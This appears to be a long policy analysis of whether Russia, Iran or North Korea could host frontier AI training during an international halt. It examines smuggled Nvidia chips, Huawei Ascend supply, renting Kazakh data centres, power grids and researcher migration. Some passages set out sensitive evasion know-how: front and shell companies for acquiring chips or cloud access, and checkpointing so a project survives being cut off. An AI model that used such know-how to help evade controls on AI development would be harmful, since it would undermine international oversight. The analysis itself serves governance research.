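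Prosecutions usually take years to prepare, however, and no court can recover a server from a data centre in Moscow. Enforcement mostly closes routes to later shipments. The US Treasury sanctioned the Indian company in October 2024, after the servers had arrived. If that trade had continued at the same pace, about 1,600 chips a month, it would have supplied 32,000 in 20 months. This is the best reason to think Russia could assemble enough chips for the slow run. A large supplier would have to stay in business for nearly two years, or several would have to operate in succession, and the buyers would have to give the chips to one project.

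### What would a halt do to the trade?

A treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues would remove the front companies' main advantage. Once its members tracked chips and monitored every large site, a cloud provider could no longer buy 50,000 chips without inspectors knowing where the chips went.

A halt would also leave many owners with chips they were no longer allowed to use as planned. Prices would fall, and some owners would look for buyers elsewhere. The chips already smuggled into China would be a particular problem because the original sellers' records do not show where they are. On Epoch AI's median estimate, one in twenty of them would be enough for the slow run. Chinese authorities could find many of these chips by inspecting data centres, but they might not want to, and the owners would have time to sell while governments negotiated.

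A host that expected a halt would do best to buy chips early, while large orders are still normal business and nobody has to account for old hardware. Chip tracking would therefore need to begin well before the halt. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. This could make new chips harder to divert, but most advanced chips already in Russia and China have no location verification.

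## Could Chinese chips or rented foreign data centres fill the gap?

A haven that can't smuggle in enough Nvidia chips could buy Chinese ones, or rent time on chips in another country. In 2026 Sber asked for Chinese chips, and the Russian government made it easier for companies to use data centres abroad.

### Sber's request in Beijing

During Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. He did not say which ones, Bryanski reported for Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* names Huawei's Ascend 950 as the most likely candidate. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips.

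The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for processing users' prompts and planned to make 750,000 of them in 2026. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has memory two and a half times as fast and is better for training.

Chinese companies were far ahead of Sber in the queue. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered $5.6 billion worth of the 950PR. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, puts the price early in the year at about 60,000 yuan (roughly $8,600) per chip. At that price, the order would be about 650,000 chips, most of the planned output, though it may have included servers or later deliveries. Tencent and Alibaba were also rushing to place orders by April, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026).

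Six months after Gref's request, there was still no deal. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they had been inconclusive, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). That could mean a polite refusal, a dispute over price or a place far down the waiting list.

Huawei has a shortage of AI chips. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in the autumn that the company could not meet even Chinese demand and had no plans for a full expansion abroad. By October the Ascend 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan, and quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months. The older 910C had already sold out in China (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*).

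But Huawei does supply chips to a limited number of foreign customers, according to Xu (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) described the company as exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. A few days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that it had put its global plans on hold. If Huawei can spare chips for a few favoured buyers, it could probably spare some for Russia if Beijing wanted it to.

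### How much of Huawei's output would a large run take?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes 32,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation, which is 3.6 per cent of that output.

The real share would be higher. Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poor for training. The rest are about 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates the 910C at 0.76 of an H100. The 950DT is worth about half an H100. Utilisation would probably also be lower than on Nvidia chips, because Huawei's software is less mature. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

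| Chips that the project could use | Huawei's 2026 output (H100-equivalents) | Share needed at 40% utilisation | Share needed at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ascends | 880,000 | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| 910C and 950DT | About 490,000 | 6.5% | 13% |
| 950DT only | About 160,000 | 20% | 40% |

The middle row seems the most realistic. To supply the run, Huawei would have to divert between a fifteenth and an eighth of a year's production of its better training chips. Chinese customers would be furious, but Huawei could do it. If the run lasted 900 days instead of 90, it would need only a tenth as many chips.

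Smaller amounts would also make a big difference to Russia. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output is 8,800 H100-equivalents, which may equal Russia's entire current stock of AI chips. For Iran or North Korea, 640 of Huawei's 950DT chips, a tiny fraction of its output, would be enough to break the draft treaty's ban in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. So at this scale, whether these countries get the chips depends on Beijing, which has wider reasons to favour or refuse each government.

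Chip supply becomes a physical limit for a 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP. At 20 per cent utilisation, the run would need 640,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the 910Cs and 950DTs that Huawei will make this year.

Huawei has already built a site big enough for the smaller run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 40,000 of them in a building that opened between May and August 2026. But Horinger uses about 2.1 kW and cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, both around two and a half times the figures for Colossus 2. At those rates, a site for the 10^26 run would cost $2.5 billion and draw 67 MW before cooling. These figures are rough, since Cottier and Bye's 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger's compute runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

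Huawei's future chip supply depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which its best chips use. HBM consists of memory chips stacked for speed. Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips, though by 2028 it could support around a million H100-equivalents a year. Russia might therefore have more trouble getting training chips in 2027 than later in the decade.

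If China joined a halt, ByteDance and Alibaba would need fewer chips for training, and Huawei would have more to spare for other buyers. Beijing could no longer cite a shortage and would have to enforce the treaty against Huawei, its own supplier. Huawei's new Ascend chips should be easier to track than Nvidia chips already on the grey market, because one Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, makes most of them and inspectors could count them at the factory.

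### Can a developer train a large model on Ascends?

In the best-known attempt to train a model on Chinese chips, DeepSeek could not complete a run for R2 on Huawei's Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, but concludes that developers can train on them at extra cost when they have no alternative. Developers in a haven would be in that position.

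More recent claims are encouraging for Huawei. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese hardware can already train a model larger than GigaChat 4. DeepSeek has also released tools that let developers use the same programming interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, which should make switching easier.

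Sber could use the 950PR to answer GigaChat users' questions, the kind of job the chip was made for, and move the Nvidia chips now doing that work to training. This would be easier than switching its training to Chinese chips, and it may be all that Gref had in mind. Chinese chips could then help Russia train larger models even if none were used for training.

### Could Russia make its own chips?

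Russia used to design the Baikal and Elbrus processors for servers and ordinary computers, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made them. TSMC stopped deliveries after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and more than 300,000 Baikal chips, some of them unfinished, remained in Taiwan. The Russian government then looked into moving production to two Chinese manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong. Both were unwilling because they feared secondary sanctions, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. SMIC was unwilling even though it was already under American export restrictions.

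Manufacturers label their chip technology with a length in nanometres. The length no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same area. Mikron, Russia's main chip factory, mostly works at 90 nanometres or above. A 2022 government plan aimed for 28 nanometres by 2030, while Tom's Hardware gives the target for that year as 65 nanometres. Mikron's parent company, Element, mainly makes chips for weapons and industry. Sber bought 41.9 per cent of Element for 27 billion roubles in January 2026.

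Nvidia's older processors show what meeting these targets would mean. Its largest 65-nanometre processor, from 2008, had 1.4 billion transistors, and its largest 28-nanometre processor, from 2015, had 8 billion. The H100 has 80 billion.

Even if Russia reached 28 nanometres on time, its chips would have about a tenth as many transistors as an H100. If each did a tenth of an H100's work, a project would need 320,000 of them to replace 32,000 H100s, along with several times as much electricity and a much larger network. It would also have to import HBM, and China cannot make enough of that for itself.

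Russia also lacks the machines to make 28-nanometre chips. Its first modern lithography machine, which its developers announced in 2025, prints circuits onto silicon at 350 nanometres. A 28-nanometre factory would therefore need foreign equipment, which is also under export controls. Russian chipmaking may be useful for missiles and bank cards, but it will not supply the chips for frontier AI training this decade.

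### Kazakhstan's offer

Kazakhstan can legally buy the Nvidia chips that Russia cannot. On 26 November 2026 its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended Sber's AI conference in Moscow and told Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market and could rely on "comprehensive assistance". He did not publicly promise them any Nvidia chips. Yandex already has a large business in Kazakhstan, so he may have been thinking mainly of taxis, deliveries and banking.

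However, Kazakhstan will soon have much more computing power to rent out. In October Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, announced a $2 billion AI centre and said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300, a chip about two and a half times as powerful as the H100. These servers normally hold eight chips each, so the full order would equal about 6,000 H100s. That could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 16 months if the centre did nothing else.

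The Kazakh government's own project is much larger. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* describes a planned $10 billion site with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Ekibastuz, a coal and power town in the north-east. If the chips were as powerful as the B300, the full site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents and could do 10^27 FLOP in under four months. The first 186 MW should open in 2027. A Russian project with access to Ekibastuz would not need a large cluster at home.

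Russia has removed one of its own legal obstacles to using data centres abroad. A decree that Putin signed on 2 November lets a government commission authorise their use with the FSB's consent. It also requires owners of private data centres to reserve a tenth of their capacity for the state. Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) notes that Ukrainian drones had hit Yandex, Sber and VK data centres in October.

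Russia's permission to use foreign data centres looks like an emergency measure for keeping Russian services online. Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya'da yurt dışındaki veri merkezlerinin kullanımına izin verildi* reports that it is temporary. The commission might interpret it broadly enough to cover a training run, but the FSB would have to accept that the weights of Russia's best model were on foreign machines, where the owner or another intelligence service might copy them. Neither Sber nor Yandex has said publicly whether it will move anything abroad.

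Freedom Holding would be reluctant to rent data-centre capacity to Russian AI developers. Its founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with Russia. The parent company is incorporated in Nevada and trades on Nasdaq, so it has to obey American sanctions wherever its servers are, including the full blocking sanctions that Sber has been under since April 2022.

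### What US law says about remote access

The US Commerce Department has long held that renting out computing time is not in itself an export. Under the rules at the start of 2026, a foreign company that could not legally import H100s could therefore rent them in a third country.

There are exceptions. In May 2025 the department warned that suppliers may need a licence if they know that a cloud company will use their chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of customers from Russia, Iran, North Korea, China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Sanctions law goes further and bars US persons from renting computing to Sber, Iran or North Korea for any purpose. Foreign cloud companies that do so risk secondary sanctions.

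The remaining gap is narrow but useful to Russia. A Russian firm on no sanctions list could rent data-centre capacity from a non-American owner for apparently civilian work. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as it controls their export. The department can already attach conditions to individual chip licences, including limits on who may use the chips.

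Kazakhstan is exposed to all of this because it needs American licences to keep buying chips. Waiting for a licence delayed the opening of its first national supercomputer. It has also joined both Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and supply chains, and a rival organisation based in Shanghai. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reports that Washington is signalling that Kazakhstan may not be able to stay in both. If Washington found a Russian frontier project at Ekibastuz, it could stop the remaining deliveries. Threats should work much better on Kazakhstan than on Russia, because Kazakhstan has a $10 billion project to lose.

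### What happens when the owner pulls the plug?

How quickly a project could lose its rented chips depends on who owns them. An American cloud company can close an account within minutes. The US government cannot directly cut off access to chips that a Kazakh company owns, so it would have to put pressure on the company or the Kazakh government, which might take weeks or months.

A developer that lost access to a rented data centre could still keep its model. A full checkpoint of a model the size of GigaChat 4, including the extra data needed to resume training, might take up 10 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry that to Moscow in a little over two hours. If the developer saved a copy every day, it would lose at most a day's work when the owner cut it off. It would then have to find another cluster, and few places have tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare.

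Renting is therefore more useful for a short run than for a slow one. A team might finish a 90-day run before anyone identified it. For the 900-day run, it would have to hide its identity for two and a half years, and probably keep renting from the same provider throughout.

Tom's Hardware's *China's AI chip pivot accelerates as US export restrictions bite* reports that some Chinese companies routed training runs through overseas subsidiaries, which shows that large customers can train abroad. The United States has no general embargo on China, so cloud companies can openly accept many Chinese customers, but a North Korean customer would have to hide its identity.

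In 2024, Hyuk Kim warned in 38 North that North Korea could use shell companies to access cloud services and train AI for its military, as DatacenterDynamics reported at the time. He did not accuse any provider of having such a customer. His evidence was mostly North Korean research papers, including one on a war-game simulation that used reinforcement learning.

Regulation has changed less since that warning than one might have expected. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. It had not finalised the rule by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, North Korean IT workers have become better at posing as other people online, which would help them open a cloud account.

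The price is also low. Renting the 320 H100s needed to break the draft treaty's ban in 90 days would cost between $1 million and $2 million at market rates, and an order of this size would look ordinary. No public evidence shows that North Korea has placed such an order. Renting 32,000 chips for the same period would cost $100 million to $210 million, and any provider would want to know a lot about such a large customer.

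Under the draft treaty's monitoring rules, even the small order would be hard to hide in member countries. A Russian project would then have to rent computing power in a country outside the treaty. If China had not joined, it would be the obvious choice, because Sber could rent Ascend chips there that no American licence covers. If China had joined and Kazakhstan had not, Ekibastuz would be attractive, but a developer free to move might prefer to relocate to Kazakhstan without involving Russia.

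## Is there enough electricity?

A project that trains at home instead of renting chips abroad has to power its own. The slow run on 32,000 H100s needs a steady 45 to 67 MW for 900 days, and the 90-day run needs ten times as much power. Both runs use the same total energy, between 1 and 1.4 terawatt-hours (TWh). Each of the three states generates many times that in a year.

| Host state | Electricity generated per year | Share for a 45–67 MW site | Share for a 450–670 MW site |
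|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,166 TWh (2025) | 0.03–0.05% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Iran | About 380 TWh before the 2026 war | 0.10–0.15% | 1.0–1.5% |
| North Korea | About 25 TWh | 1.6–2.3% | 16–23% |

The Russian total comes from TASS's *Electricity generation in Russia falls by 1.2% in 2025* (2026), and the North Korean total is a rounded South Korean government estimate. These totals are only a rough guide to whether a site could get enough power, because the lines serving it must be able to deliver that power even at peak demand. The site also needs cooling, backup power, fast network links and transformers to lower the voltage. A country can therefore have plenty of power stations but too few places where a developer could connect a 45 MW site.

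### Why Russia runs short despite its size

Russia's power plants have a total capacity of 271 GW. Demand reached a record 177.5 GW on 26 January 2026, according to Fyodor Opadchy's *Энергосистемы России* (2026), a presentation by the head of the company that runs the national grid. The difference of more than 90 GW would be enough for well over a hundred of the larger sites, but much of it is unavailable on a January evening, when some plants are under repair, rivers are low and solar panels produce nothing. Other plants have power to spare but no free lines to carry it to the cities.

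Data centres have also grown faster than the grid. According to Opadchy, existing data centres are allowed to draw 4,325 MW, up from 1,762 MW in July 2023. His count includes cryptocurrency mining, which he doesn't list separately. Grid companies have approved connections for another 4,189 MW. SBS Consulting's *Development of Data Centers as a challenge for the energy sectors* (2026) calls the planned growth a "surprise" for the power industries of Russia and Iran, among others.

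About half of the existing capacity is in Siberia, where large dams provide cheap electricity. But Opadchy expects Siberia to be 5.4 TWh short in 2031 if river levels are average, whereas without any data centres it would have 6.4 TWh to spare. In a dry year it would fall short even if every data centre and mining farm closed. A 450 MW site running all year would add 3.9 TWh to the deficit. Supply and demand can also be far apart within Siberia, and planners intend to bring more power to the south-east over a new line about 1,420 km long.

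Moscow has most of the customers and engineers but not enough power or rack space. In February, www1.ru (2026), citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reported that grid companies there have stopped signing connection agreements for data centres. An independent energy expert it cited expects new power plants between 2027 and 2030, and the high-voltage lines only between 2030 and 2032. Moscow's existing data centres had fewer than 1,400 free racks, the cabinets that hold servers. The slow run needs 4,000 servers, each drawing about 10 kW, at least as much as many ordinary racks can supply.

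The Far East appears more attractive because of its climate and electricity prices. www1.ru's *Russia can earn billions from data center services exports* (2026) reports that outdoor air around Khabarovsk can cool the equipment for eight or nine months a year, and that companies in special development zones pay 4.5 to 6.5 roubles per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity for the whole slow run would cost between about $50 million and $115 million, which is small compared with the $1.8 billion cost of the site. But by Opadchy's count, all the data centres in the Far East together may draw only 7.2 MW. Electricity demand in the region also reached a record last winter, and a 450 MW site would use almost a fifth as much power as Khabarovsk and its surroundings did at their peak.

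Russian data centres are also short of money and equipment. Despite its headline, TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026) is about 38 projects that developers suspended over three years because of power shortages and expensive loans. The projects were worth 168.6 billion roubles in total, or about $54 million each, so the average one was roughly one-thirtieth of the size a haven would need. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Data Centers in russia Are Failing En Masse* (2026) describes worn-out batteries, diesel generators and cooling systems that owners struggle to replace under sanctions. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian data centres as failing, and the report mostly concerns small, old sites. A new site would probably get its cooling and backup power equipment from China, which makes plenty of both.

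### Putin's "bottleneck"

On 26 November 2026, at Sber's AI conference in Moscow, Putin said that shortages of electricity and grid capacity, along with complex components, were becoming a "bottleneck" in the technological race. Vesti.ru's *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ* (2026) quotes him as speaking of the giant computing centres now being built, without naming a country. Reuters interpreted the remark as an admission about Russia. Its story, translated into Russian in Charter97.org's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), also reports him as saying that overcoming these barriers would require large new investments.

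The general reading is plausible, because power is short in many places. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), up to half of the world's data-centre projects due in 2026 could be late, partly for lack of power and grid equipment. But the description also fits Russia. Two weeks before the speech, The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported that the country's AI industry was already struggling to get chips and electricity before the drone strikes.

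A week earlier, Putin had told the APEC summit in China that access to energy gave Russia considerable potential in AI, according to Kommersant's *Путин назвал Россию хорошим партнером для желающих развивать ИИ стран* (2026). His investment envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, went further on 25 November and claimed that Russia's cheap energy could solve AI's power shortage, RIA Novosti (2026) reports. Both men were trying to attract foreign partners. Their claims are broadly consistent with the Moscow speech, because a country can have cheap fuel and big power stations and still need years to build power lines.

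In the same speech Putin called for more nuclear plants, large and small, and for partnerships with private investors to build data centres faster (Kommersant). Life.ru (2026) reports that he had already told the government to prepare a programme by the end of 2026 for data centres in Yakutia and the Kuzbass coal region. Kuzbass is on the Siberian grid, which Opadchy expects to run short of power.

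Nuclear power will not change much this decade. Russia plans to open about 5 GW of reactors by 2031 but also to close 3 GW. ServerNews reported in June that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and the nuclear university MEPhI are working on very small reactors of 5 to 50 MW for data centres. One of the largest could just about power the slow run if the cooling were efficient, but these reactors are still in development. Building beside an existing plant would be quicker. Rosatom already has a data centre next to its Kalinin nuclear plant, between Moscow and St Petersburg, with a planned supply of about 48 MW. That is roughly what the slow run's site would need, although other customers use the data centre.

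### What could Moscow take from other users?

The shortage mostly affects companies that wait their turn for a grid connection, and a project under the Kremlin's protection wouldn't have to wait. Some of the capacity in the queue may also never be used. The Energy Ministry has discussed charging large users for the maximum capacity they reserve, to reduce the building of unused connections, according to Interfax's *Russian Energy Ministry discusses payment by data centers for maximum grid capacity* (2026). www1.ru's *Mining, AI, and Data Centers Begin to Compete for Electricity in Russia* (2026) describes a proposal to make data-centre owners help build the new power infrastructure they need. The government could exempt a favoured project from either rule.

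Cryptocurrency miners are the easiest users to displace. Russia has already banned mining in several regions that are short of power, including the south of Irkutsk region and the North Caucasus. Opadchy's estimates imply that the bans save 3.35 TWh a year, or about 380 MW on average. That is most of what the larger site needs, but the savings are spread over many places and the local grids need the power.

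Mining farms that remain open may be more useful to a haven than the power saved by closing others. They already have transformers and large grid connections, often near a dam. BitRiver, a Russian mining company, has operated a site of about 100 MW at Bratsk in Siberia. A developer would have to install better cooling, backup power and a fast network, since mining machines tolerate heat and dust and exchange little data. American companies have converted mining farms into AI data centres, which is usually faster than waiting for a new grid connection.

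To supply 450 MW, the government would have to take power from heavy industry. The aluminium smelter at Bratsk uses well over 1 GW, so the larger site would take between a quarter and two-fifths of the smelter's supply. The smelter would produce roughly 260,000 to 390,000 tonnes less metal for each year the site ran at full power. Its owner would object, and restarting the idle production lines afterwards would take months. But the power lines are already in place, and building them is what delays ordinary projects most.

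Chips are therefore the tighter limit for Russia. The 5,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents it probably has would draw only 10 to 21 MW at 2.1 kW each, or somewhat more because many are older models. Even 30 MW would be less than 1 per cent of the existing capacity of its data centres and mining farms. If China supplied the chips, electricity could become the tighter limit for the larger site. At the Horinger data centre's rate, with the same allowance for cooling, Huawei chips equal to 320,000 H100s would need about 940 MW. Russia could find that much power, but probably not at one site without closing something important.

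### Iran's blackouts

Iran had a serious power shortage even before the war. In the summers of 2024 and 2025, demand exceeded what its plants could deliver by about 15 to 20 GW at the worst hours. The government closed offices, rationed electricity to steel and cement works, and cut power to households for hours at a time. In winter, heating uses so much of the country's natural gas that power stations run short of fuel. These shortages follow years of subsidised prices and too little investment, even though Iran has some of the largest gas reserves in the world.

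The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and a two-week ceasefire followed on 8 April, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). With the war still unresolved, it is unclear how much generating capacity Iran has lost. Damage to gas fields and pipelines would matter as much as damage to power plants, because gas produces most of Iran's electricity. But the bombing of factories also reduced demand for power, so the shortage may have grown by less than the amount of supply lost.

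The slow run's 45 to 67 MW would add little to a gap of 15 to 20 GW. Iranian officials have blamed unlicensed cryptocurrency miners for using well over 1 GW, many times as much. The state has also supported a similar site before, a Chinese-Iranian mining farm at Rafsanjan, in the south-east, with a supply of 175 MW. The authorities cut it off when blackouts spread in January 2021. An AI project would need a promise that its power would not be cut, and the government would be under pressure to break it every summer.

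Training can cope with planned power cuts better than most industries, because the developer can resume from a checkpoint. If the site lost power for four hours every day, the slow run would take 1,080 days instead of 900. If it closed for three months each summer, the run would take about 1,200. Sudden failures do more harm because they can damage equipment, so the site would need good batteries even if it had no generators. The developer could also build its own gas-fired plant, since the Iranian company MAPNA makes turbines, but the plant would compete for the same scarce gas in winter.

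Electricity also costs little compared with the income from renting out the chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1,000 a year to power an H100 at American prices, while renting one out brings in more than $15,000. An Iranian project could outbid almost any factory for power if the government allowed it to. For the slow run, chips are clearly a tighter limit than power, because Iran is much less likely to get the 320,000 chips than the electricity to run them. A 450 to 670 MW site would increase the shortage by 2 to 4 per cent. That would be hard to defend in public but possible for a government that already rations electricity to steelworks.

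### North Korea and the limits of rationing

North Korea generates 25 TWh a year, an average of about 2.9 GW, for some 26 million people. Its plants have a nominal capacity of around 8 GW, but many are old or short of fuel and spare parts. More than half the electricity comes from dams, which produce much less in the dry winter and spring. Colossus 2 in Memphis uses about a third as much power as North Korea generates on average.

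The North Korean government could still supply the slow run. It already gives priority to Pyongyang, the arms industry and some other users, and it doesn't have to answer to voters for blackouts in provincial towns. At 45 to 67 MW, the site would use about 2% of national output. Building it beside a dam would avoid the grid's worst problems, though low water would limit how much it could run in the dry months.

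Diesel generators would be a poor substitute. Producing 45 MW for a year would burn around 80,000 tonnes of diesel, or about 600,000 barrels. The UN allows North Korea to import only 500,000 barrels of refined oil products a year. It smuggles in more than that, but the project would have to compete with the army for fuel. The UN ban on machinery and electrical equipment also covers generators, transformers and industrial cooling units, so the project would have to smuggle in much of the data centre's equipment as well as the chips.

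The larger site, however, would take between a sixth and a quarter of the country's electricity for 90 days. That is more than the Huichon dams, among the main power stations serving Pyongyang, can produce at their full capacity of 300 MW. The power would also have to be steady. Chips in a large training run work and pause almost in unison, so demand can jump or fall by a large fraction within a second. Such swings are a nuisance on the American grid, but on a grid averaging 2.9 GW, a sudden change of 200 or 300 MW could cause a general blackout unless the site had large batteries or kept the chips busy with useless calculations during the pauses.

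For a 45 MW site, chips limit North Korea more than electricity does, as in Russia and Iran. For a 450 MW site, it has neither the chips nor the power, and the power would take longer to obtain. A friendly government could deliver 320,000 chips within weeks, but new power stations would take years to build. The only fast way to get the power would be a line from the Chinese grid across the Yalu river, which would let Beijing cut off the supply at any time.

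## Would researchers and capital come?

A site with chips and electricity also needs people who can keep a large training run going. Russia has some, since Sber's engineers trained GigaChat 4, but it has lost many programmers since 2022. Iran educates good engineers but struggles to keep them. North Korea doesn't let its engineers leave, but very few of them are likely to have worked on a large model.

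### Who is already there?

Russia still benefits from the Soviet Union's investment in mathematics, and Russian speakers have long worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) describes the country as a youth academy for AI talent because many of its best graduates leave for Britain and the United States.

Russia had been losing specialists steadily before it invaded Ukraine, and then many left at once. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad and that up to 10 per cent of IT companies' staff had left and not come back, according to The Moscow Times (2022). He said 80 per cent of those who had left still worked for Russian companies.

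An independent count gave a figure close to his. Wachs (2022), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, rechecked the listed locations of very active software developers who had been in Russia in February 2021. By November 2022, 11.1 per cent listed a new country, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers from comparable countries in the region. Another 13.2 per cent had hidden their location, so the share who left may be a good deal higher.

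The number who have returned is less certain. In April 2024 Shadayev's ministry claimed that two-thirds were back (The Moscow Times, *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says*, 2024). Another Moscow Times article (2024) gave an estimate that over half were still abroad, and reported that some had returned because they ran short of money or because tech workers were exempt from military service. The Bell's *Are Russia’s war emigrants heading home?* describes a survey of 8,500 Russian emigrants, not only tech workers, that found no mass return between 2023 and 2024. The survey seems more reliable than the ministry's claim, which was a response to press reports that more tech workers wanted to leave.

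For frontier training, the best few hundred people matter more than the total number of AI workers. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in Russia's tech sector and now runs a start-up in Prague, estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of Russia's most talented AI workers have left, To Vima reports, though this is one emigrant's guess. Enough good engineers stayed for Sber to train GigaChat 4, a large model, but a shortage of them could help explain why Sber has been slower to master the later stages of training, where there is less published work to copy.

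Russia's Labour Ministry has predicted a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030, but in June 2026 the minister, Anton Kotyakov, said the shortage had eased, perhaps only temporarily, according to CNews. A favoured project could outbid other employers for ordinary programmers, but it would have more trouble outbidding the armed forces and their suppliers. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, an October 2026 Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies, found that the industry has adapted to military needs and that civilian universities are also involved.

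An Iranian government roadmap calls for 600,000 trained AI experts by March 2031, according to Recorded Future's *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025). That is many times Scher and colleagues' estimate of how many people worldwide can do research on AI algorithms, so most of the 600,000 must be people who can use AI at work. Iran has nothing near that scale now, and the company that claims to have the country's biggest AI research centre lists a little over 150 specialists.

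Many Iranians who could fill such jobs want to leave. In a 2021 report by the Iran Migration Observatory, 50 per cent of people in the start-up community and 44 per cent of graduates were planning to emigrate. They blamed low pay, censorship and unpredictable rules for the internet. Not everyone who plans to emigrate does so, but the figures predate two wars, which are unlikely to have made people keener to stay.

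In December 2024, Iran's government announced monthly grants of 15 million tomans for PhD students, partly to stop them leaving. Recorded Future converts this to $3,564, but at the exchange rates implied by the budget figures in the same report, it is worth $300 to $360. Government projects also take up the time of experts who stay. More than 100 professors and researchers worked on the national AI platform, and about 70 professors worked on an AI assistant for government ministers. Recorded Future thinks this work comes at the expense of research.

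North Korea has no comparable surveys, and its hackers are easier to count than its AI researchers. South Korean intelligence estimated that it had about 8,400 hackers in 2024. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team thinks more people work on the country's cyber operations than ever, with skills approaching those of China and Russia. Moranbong University sends military intelligence talented graduates, often from well-connected families.

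The state could immediately order 200 of these people into an AI laboratory, but they would first have to learn how to run a large cluster. The best hackers are also among the state's biggest earners, so moving them would cost it money.

### Who would move?

A relocated project would need perhaps a few hundred people, including a few dozen with enough experience to lead the work. This is a guess, but the paper on DeepSeek-R1 lists about 200 contributors. If 10,000 people worldwide have the right skills, a haven could staff a team of 100 by attracting 1% of them. The team would also need the right mix of skills, because someone who knows how to design a training run may not know how to repair the network it runs on.

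Without a survey of AI researchers, the nearest evidence comes from Russian scientists after the Soviet collapse, when the West feared they would sell their knowledge of weapons. State funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed scientists whose knowledge might be useful for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state.

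Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, gives more detail on the survey, which covered over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Among scientists who had received Western research grants, 12 per cent were willing to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Ball concluded that the grants worked. That may be right, but scientists who win Western grants may have had better prospects and more friendly contacts in the West to begin with.

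Far fewer scientists went than had said they might. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) found that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. Most people who are unhappy at work look for another job in their own country or in a more pleasant one.

AI researchers would need the money less than Russian scientists did in the 1990s, since many already have savings or shares worth millions of dollars. But a halt would ban their work in most of the world, whereas the Russians only lacked funding. It is hard to know which difference matters more. If even 1 per cent acted on the wish to continue, a haven would have the team it needs.

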